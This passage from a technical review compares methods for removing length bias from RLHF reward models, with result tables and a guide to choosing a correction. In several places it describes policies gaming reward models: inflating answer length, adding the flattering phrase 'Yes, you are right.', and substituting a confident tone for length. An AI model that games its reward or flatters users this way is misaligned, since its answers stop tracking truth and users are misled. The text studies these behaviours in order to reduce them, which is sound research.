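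ALBM is based on the assumption that the length people want can be predicted from the prompt, and that the labels reflect it. It can therefore still favour long answers where users prefer them. But it learns this preference from the same labels, so if labellers reward invented detail on some type of question, ALBM can learn to reward it too.

### Whether the corrections do harm

Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with ordinary training, with the balancing method of Singhal and colleagues, and with ODIN. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on WebGPT each time:

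| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Failures when the chosen answer was shorter | Failures on all other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The paper argues that balancing and ODIN overcorrect, because they lower accuracy and more than double the failures on questions where length matters. Failures do rise this much on the pairs in the last column, which the paper calls "length-sensitive", but the name is misleading. According to an appendix, a pair counts as length-sensitive whenever the chosen answer wasn't the shorter one, and nobody judged whether the question called for a long answer.

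Always picking the longer answer would almost never fail on these pairs, so removing a length shortcut must raise the failure rate. In the earlier example, length overrode the model's factual judgment, which was right in 70% of pairs. Setting the weight on length to zero raises failures on agreeing pairs from 0 to 30% and lowers overall accuracy from 80% to 70%, even though the model now picks the more factual answer as often as its judgment allows.

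The WebGPT figures fit this explanation as well as they fit overcorrection. Deciding between the two would require knowing why the longer answers won.

ALBM's result is also less clear than its correlation of −0.02 suggests. The failure rates imply that it still chose the longer answer in roughly 60% of pairs, which could reflect either the length preference the researchers wanted to keep or the loophole with mixed prompts. In four comparisons on two other datasets and two other base models, ALBM was always more accurate than balancing and ODIN, but it beat ordinary training only once.

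The trained policies provide better evidence of overcorrection. The starting model's answers averaged 198 tokens, and training on the ordinary reward model raised this to 261. Training on the balanced reward model instead gave an average of 125, and GPT-4o preferred that policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 45%. ODIN's policy averaged 206 tokens and was preferred about as often as the ordinary policy (28% against 31%), while ALBM's averaged 228 and was preferred more often (37% against 28%). GPT-4o may favour detail as the labellers do, and Bu and colleagues didn't check any facts.

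### Scoring one answer under two requests

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, change the prompt and keep the answer fixed. They first showed that some reward models make little use of the prompt. After training six models on OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they replaced each test prompt with a random one. The models still scored the same answer higher in at least 85% of pairs, and their accuracy barely changed.

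Their method adds two kinds of training pair to the ordinary ones:

- The chosen answer appears once with its original prompt and once with a length limit that it breaks. The original prompt should give the higher score.
- The rejected answer appears once with its original prompt and once with a length limit that it meets. The prompt with the limit should give the higher score.

The loss for the new pairs is

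loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x with broken limit, chosen)) − λ · log sigmoid(r(x with met limit, rejected) − r(x, rejected)),

where x is the original prompt and λ sets the balance between the two kinds. Both kinds are necessary. With only the first, the model could fit the pairs by scoring every prompt with a limit lower, and with only the second it could do the opposite. Accuracy fell close to that of ordinary training when the researchers left either one out.

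Each new pair contains the same answer twice, so truth, style and detail don't differ within the pair, and it can't teach the model to penalise a well-supported long answer. This is an advantage over methods that train scores not to correlate with length. But the approach also assumes that a model that has learned to recognise length as a separate requirement will stop rewarding length when the prompt doesn't mention it. Cai and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it is the test results.

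GPT-4o rewrote each test pair twice, once to make the chosen answer shorter and once to make it longer. Across the six models, accuracy was 54–61% with ordinary training, 56–68% with ODIN and 70–73% with the new method. Policies trained with PPO on two of the new method's reward models wrote shorter answers and won more comparisons than those trained with ODIN. The rewrites were supposed to keep the meaning, but GPT-4o has added and dropped content in similar tasks. The labels recorded general preference, not factuality specifically.

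### Fitting the shape of the bias

A constant penalty per token is wrong if the bias doesn't grow linearly with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, then trained a small network to predict its scores from length alone. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes dipping slightly. If the bias stops growing at 100 tokens, a linear penalty fitted to shorter answers would subtract four times as much as it should from a 400-token answer.

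They then trained the two models in turn, eight steps at a time. The small network kept refitting the curve, while the reward model minimised

loss = preference loss + |ρ(r, score predicted from length)|.

They reported accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen answer was longer (58% of the test set) and pairs in which the rejected one was:

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: all | Chosen longer | Rejected longer | Gemma 2 9B: all | Chosen longer | Rejected longer |
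|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The fitted curve nearly closed the gap between the two groups and barely reduced overall accuracy. Zhao and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy on pairs with a longer chosen answer as a sign that the model has stopped relying on the shortcut, whereas Bu and colleagues interpreted the same kind of drop as a sign of harm. Here the stable overall accuracy favours Zhao and colleagues' interpretation, because the model must have learned other signals that predict the labels about as well.

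Answers chosen using the debiased scores also did better with an AI judge. In best-of-eight sampling with Qwen, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, and the average answer shrank from 148 to 125 tokens. But the method treats everything in the score that length can predict as bias, including credit for detail. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers. They measured general preference and instruction following, but not factuality.

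### Making scores independent of length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, compare whole distributions of scores instead of a correlation or a curve. They sort answers into bins by length and train with

loss = preference loss + λ · (sum of MMD over all pairs of bins).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two distributions are. It can detect a difference in spread or shape even when the averages are equal, so it covers patterns that can remain when the correlation is zero.

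The goal is a reward model whose score stays the same when only an answer's length changes. The paper notes that equal distributions are necessary for this but not sufficient. Suppose long answers deserve one point more on average because they contain more true claims, and the model takes one point off for length. The average score is then the same in every bin, yet padding an answer lowers its score, and long answers get no net credit for their extra claims. A second version of the method compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones. Long answers can then score higher overall if people chose them more often, so the model can reward useful detail but can also learn the labellers' bias.

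In tests on general instructions with Llama 3 8B, both versions gave higher win rates at similar lengths than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. As λ increased, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher among 50 samples per prompt. That could mean less bias towards length or the start of a bias towards brevity.

The researchers also tested their method on flattery. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. With an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The first version of the penalty lowered this to 62.6% and the second to 19.8%. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct. On another task, classifying film reviews, the second version reduced accuracy from about 74% to 58–61%.

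### Splitting the representation

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to remove the unwanted property before the reward model sees the text. An encoder compresses each prompt and answer into two groups of hidden variables. One may depend on a known nuisance, such as length, while a penalty keeps the other independent of it. In outline, the encoder minimises

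reconstruction error + β · (mismatch with the expected distribution) + λ · (dependence of the second group on the nuisance).

A small reward model then learns only from the second group. The researchers prove that this group can recover everything in the text that is independent of the nuisance, if the nuisance affects the other variables strongly enough.

When the method is used to correct for length, this guarantee doesn't protect factual detail. The number of true claims in an answer is usually related to its length, so the method would put that detail in the group it discards. The researchers tested the method on flattery rather than length, using questions with known answers, so accuracy did measure correctness here. In the worst test condition, the method chose the correct answer 63% of the time, compared with 54% for the penalty of Wang and colleagues and 47% for ordinary training.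 The models were small and the answers short, so these results are only weak evidence of how the method would perform on long factual text.

A second proof does not require the nuisance variable to be measured, but it requires several labellers with different habits. It treats features that influence every labeller as intended and features that influence only some as spurious. Length therefore counts as intended if every labeller likes long answers, and truth counts as spurious if some labellers never check facts.

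### Choosing a correction

The choice depends on the fault in the data:

| Fault | What to try | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The more factual answer is usually longer, but the labels are accurate | Fitted curve or two outputs | A model that can partly judge factuality |
| Labellers reward padding | Length term fitted together with claim counts | Some answers that differ only in padding |
| Users want long answers to some prompts and short ones to others | ALBM, or pairs with explicit length limits | Labels or instructions that reflect what users want |
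| Labels favour short answers | Two outputs, with the sign of the length term reversed | A count of how often the shorter answer won |
| The model doesn't know the facts | No length correction | The evidence in the model's input |
| Labellers didn't notice the errors | No length correction | New labels |

All of these corrections have a strength setting, which a developer should choose using a few hundred held-out pairs with verified claims. These should include pairs where the more factual answer is longer, pairs where it is shorter, and pairs that differ only in padding. At the best setting, padding does not affect the score, and the more factual answer scores higher about equally often whether it is the longer or the shorter one. Zero correlation between score and length is the wrong target when detail should count. In the invented example, scores still rise from 0.5 to 1.5 as the answers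 get longer, even with the right penalty.

A length correction can't add information that the labels lack. Suppose labellers compare two equally long answers, one correctly dating the Eiffel Tower's opening to 1889 and the other dating it to 1925, without looking up the date. Each answer wins about half the time, so the best weight on the date is zero, with or without a length correction, and the reward model doesn't favour the correct date. If the labellers also prefer a confident tone, removing length leaves tone as the most useful signal, and the policy may exploit tone instead, a problem known as bias substitution.
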